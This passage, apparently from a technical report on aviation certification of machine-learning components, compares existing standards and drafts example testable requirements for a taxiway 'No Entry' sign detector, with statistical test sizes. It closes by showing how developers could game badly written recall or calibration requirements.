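Asaadi and colleagues had no accuracy requirement for their network, so they could report only the distribution. They left connecting it to the probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centre line for later work. An assurance case therefore needs a limit from another source, but it is a good place for reviewers to ask whether that limit suits the architecture.

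### What existing standards fix

Several documents outside aviation already define measurements for machine learning. ISO/IEC TS 4213 (ISO, 2022) specifies methods for measuring the performance of classifiers. The sign detector's developers could use these methods because it chooses between "sign" and "no sign", but the methods don't cover a network that estimates the positions of runway corners. ISO confirmed the document in 2025 and plans to replace it. The draft replacement adds clustering, recommendation and regression, which covers numerical outputs such as positions. The draft has reached the enquiry stage. The Serbian standards institute (ISS) lists its registration date as 29 May 2026 on the page *ISO/IEC DIS 4213*.

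The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks, meaning how well they perform when their inputs change. Part 1 is an overview of assessment methods, and Part 2 explains how to use formal methods, which prove mathematically that an output stays within limits for every input in a given range. Engineers still have to decide which range matters. A proof that small changes in brightness don't affect the sign detector has little value if low sun changes the image much more. Pai proposes dividing the permitted failure probability between failures on disturbed inputs and ordinary failures on new inputs, rather than treating robustness separately.

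ECSS gives more practical advice than the ISO documents, judging by ISO's summaries of them. It recommends using the test set only once, keeping artificially altered images out of it, and testing separately on important subsets, such as images in poor light or the most dangerous hazards in a collision-avoidance system. But its typical test set is a share of the available data, about 10% for collections of fewer than 10,000 samples and 1% for those above a million. A team with 9,000 images would have 900 for testing. Even with no failures, the test would show only that the error rate is below 0.33% at 95% confidence, and the safety assessment might require a lower rate.

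The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and their providers to declare accuracy metrics and levels. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) calls the choices behind accuracy evaluations difficult. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, have the task of writing supporting standards. These standards must cover products as different as medical devices and lifts, so they can hardly set one accuracy figure for all. For aircraft, the Act takes effect through aviation law, which is why EASA has made its own proposal.

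| Document | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 4213 | Methods for measuring classifiers | Acceptable result, link to safety |
| ISO/IEC 24029, Parts 1 and 2 | Ways to assess robustness, including formal proof | Range of disturbances, acceptable change in output |
| ECSS-E-HB-40-02A | Good practice for data and testing, a rule of thumb for F1 | Choice of metric, acceptable level for each application |
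| EU AI Act | Duty to reach an appropriate accuracy and declare it | Metric and number |
| DO-178C at level D | Tests against written high-level requirements | Whether those requirements include an error rate |
| EASA's Issue 02 | Generalisation bound, link to the safety assessment | Metric, ε, δ and acceptable levels |

None of these documents sets a binding pass mark for a trained model, and ED-324 is still a draft. They mostly specify how to measure and leave others to set the limits. Aviation lacks a rule for turning a safety objective into a requirement that a test can confirm or refute.

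### What a testable requirement has to state

A requirement is testable if two competent teams with the same component and the same data would agree on whether the component passed. The table lists what a testable requirement has to contain. For each item, it gives the entry for the sign detector and an example of what can go wrong if the item is missing.

| Element | Entry for the sign detector | What can go wrong without it |
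|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Share of signs the component fails to confirm | A "success rate" may count correct alerts and ignore missed signs |
| Unit counted | One encounter with one sign | Long recordings of easy signs dominate the result |
| Population | Taxi operations in the ODD, in their expected proportions | The team tests at easy airports |
| Limit and its source | 2 × 10⁻⁴ per encounter, from the fault tree | A pass has no known effect on the aircraft's safety |
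| Confidence level | 95% | Ten encounters without a loss would be enough |
| Independence | One encounter per flight, none used in development | Near-copies count as separate evidence |
| Floors for named conditions | Less than 1% lost in each condition | The component fails every time in low sun |
| Usefulness limit | Few false alerts or withheld answers | A component that always reports a sign would pass |
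| Consequence of failure | No approval, and new data for any repeat | The team repeats the test until it passes |

Only the limit has to come from a particular safety assessment. The conditions and the unit depend on the function, while a standard could fix the confidence level and the rules for independence and repeated tests for everyone. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9%, which matches Pai's choice of δ, more than doubles the number of encounters that must be completed without a loss, from 14,978 to 34,536.

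### Two requirements for the sign detector

Both requirements below are illustrations. The allowance comes from Pai's example, and the other limits are invented.

> **Illustration 1, generalisation.** During taxi operations within the ODD, the ML component shall miss (fail to confirm) fewer than 1 in 5,000 "No Entry" signs overall, and fewer than 1 in 100 in each of clear daylight, night, rain and low sun. It shall make false confirmations on fewer than 1 flight in 100. Each limit shall be met at 95% confidence. The unit for counting misses is one encounter with a sign, from 85 metres away until the last moment at which an alert would let the aircraft stop in time. The test shall use a random sample of flights, with one randomly chosen encounter from each, and no data from these flights shall have influenced the model. Extra encounters collected to test the four conditions shall not count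 towards the overall result. The developer shall state the permitted number of misses before the test. If the component exceeds any limit, it shall not enter service, and a repeat test shall use new flights.

The overall test requires 14,978 flights without a loss, which would take an airline with 400 flights a week about 37 weeks. Counting both signs on a typical flight would halve that time, but the two signs share the same camera and often the same weather, so counting only one is safer. Each of the four condition tests requires 299 encounters without a loss.

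The 1% floor is looser than the overall limit because it is mainly meant to prevent the component from being useless in a rare condition, when pilots may also have trouble seeing the sign. If low sun occurs in 1% of encounters, a 1% loss rate in low sun uses half the overall allowance. The limit on false confirmations would allow up to 129 flights with a false confirmation among the 14,978.

The second requirement is for a version of the component that uses its own uncertainty estimate to warn the crew, for example by showing the caution "sign detection unreliable".

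> **Illustration 2, uncertainty.** The component shall lose fewer than 1 in 5,000 signs without first showing the caution, at 95% confidence. In each of the four named conditions, it shall lose fewer than 1 in 100 signs without a caution. The unit, sampling rules and named conditions are those of Illustration 1. The caution shall appear early enough for the pilot to stop the aircraft. It shall appear on fewer than 5% of all flights and on fewer than 30% of flights in any named condition, both at 95% confidence. While it is visible, the crew shall taxi as if the system were switched off. If the component exceeds any limit, the developer shall not claim safety credit for the caution.

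This requirement would replace the limit on all lost signs with a limit on lost signs that the crew was not warned about. The safety assessment would have to treat a caution as an announced loss of the function and account for its effect on the crew's workload. It would also need evidence that pilots respond to the caution.

Illustration 2 doesn't mention calibration, because the crew sees only the caution. Developers would still use calibration to choose the confidence level that triggers the caution. A calibration requirement would be necessary if another part of the system used the stated uncertainty directly, as with the runway detector's protection levels.

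### How to pass without making the aircraft safer

Suppose the standard had required only "a recall of at least 0.9 in the test". A developer could meet that requirement in several ways. Pai has a requirement much like this, but pairs it with a limit on lost signs for the whole component and assumes representative data.

Suppose a detector finds signs in 98% of images in good light but only 40% in low sun. The team has recorded 800 encounters in good light and 200 in low sun, with ten images per encounter. Recall is 0.864, so the detector fails. The team then records the good-light encounters again with thirty images each. Recall rises to 0.935 and the detector passes, although the model has not changed. The extra images also make the result look more certain. Illustration 1 prevents this because it counts encounters and samples flights at random.

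The team could also remove low sun from the ODD, which would raise the recall to 0.98. That would be a legitimate safety measure if crews switched the system off in low sun. If the change were only in the certification documents, the aircraft would still taxi with a detector that misses most images in those conditions. The population in a requirement therefore has to match an operating limit that crews can follow.

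A detector could also pass with a lower detection threshold. At the extreme, a detector that reports a sign in every image has a recall of 1, but the crew would soon ignore its alerts. The limit on false confirmations rules this out.

A model could meet a badly written uncertainty requirement even more easily. Suppose the requirement was "an expected calibration error below 0.02 on recorded taxi video", and one image in a hundred showed a sign. A model that always answered "no sign" with 99% confidence would never detect a sign, but it would be right 99% of the time, so its calibration error would be zero.

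No applicant is likely to submit that model, but the same metric could mislead an honest team. Because 99% of the images have no sign, the calibration error depends almost entirely on them. If the model's confidence on the images with signs were wrong by 20 percentage points, the overall calibration error would change by at most 0.002. A team that used this metric to choose between models would mostly be selecting for good calibration on images without signs.
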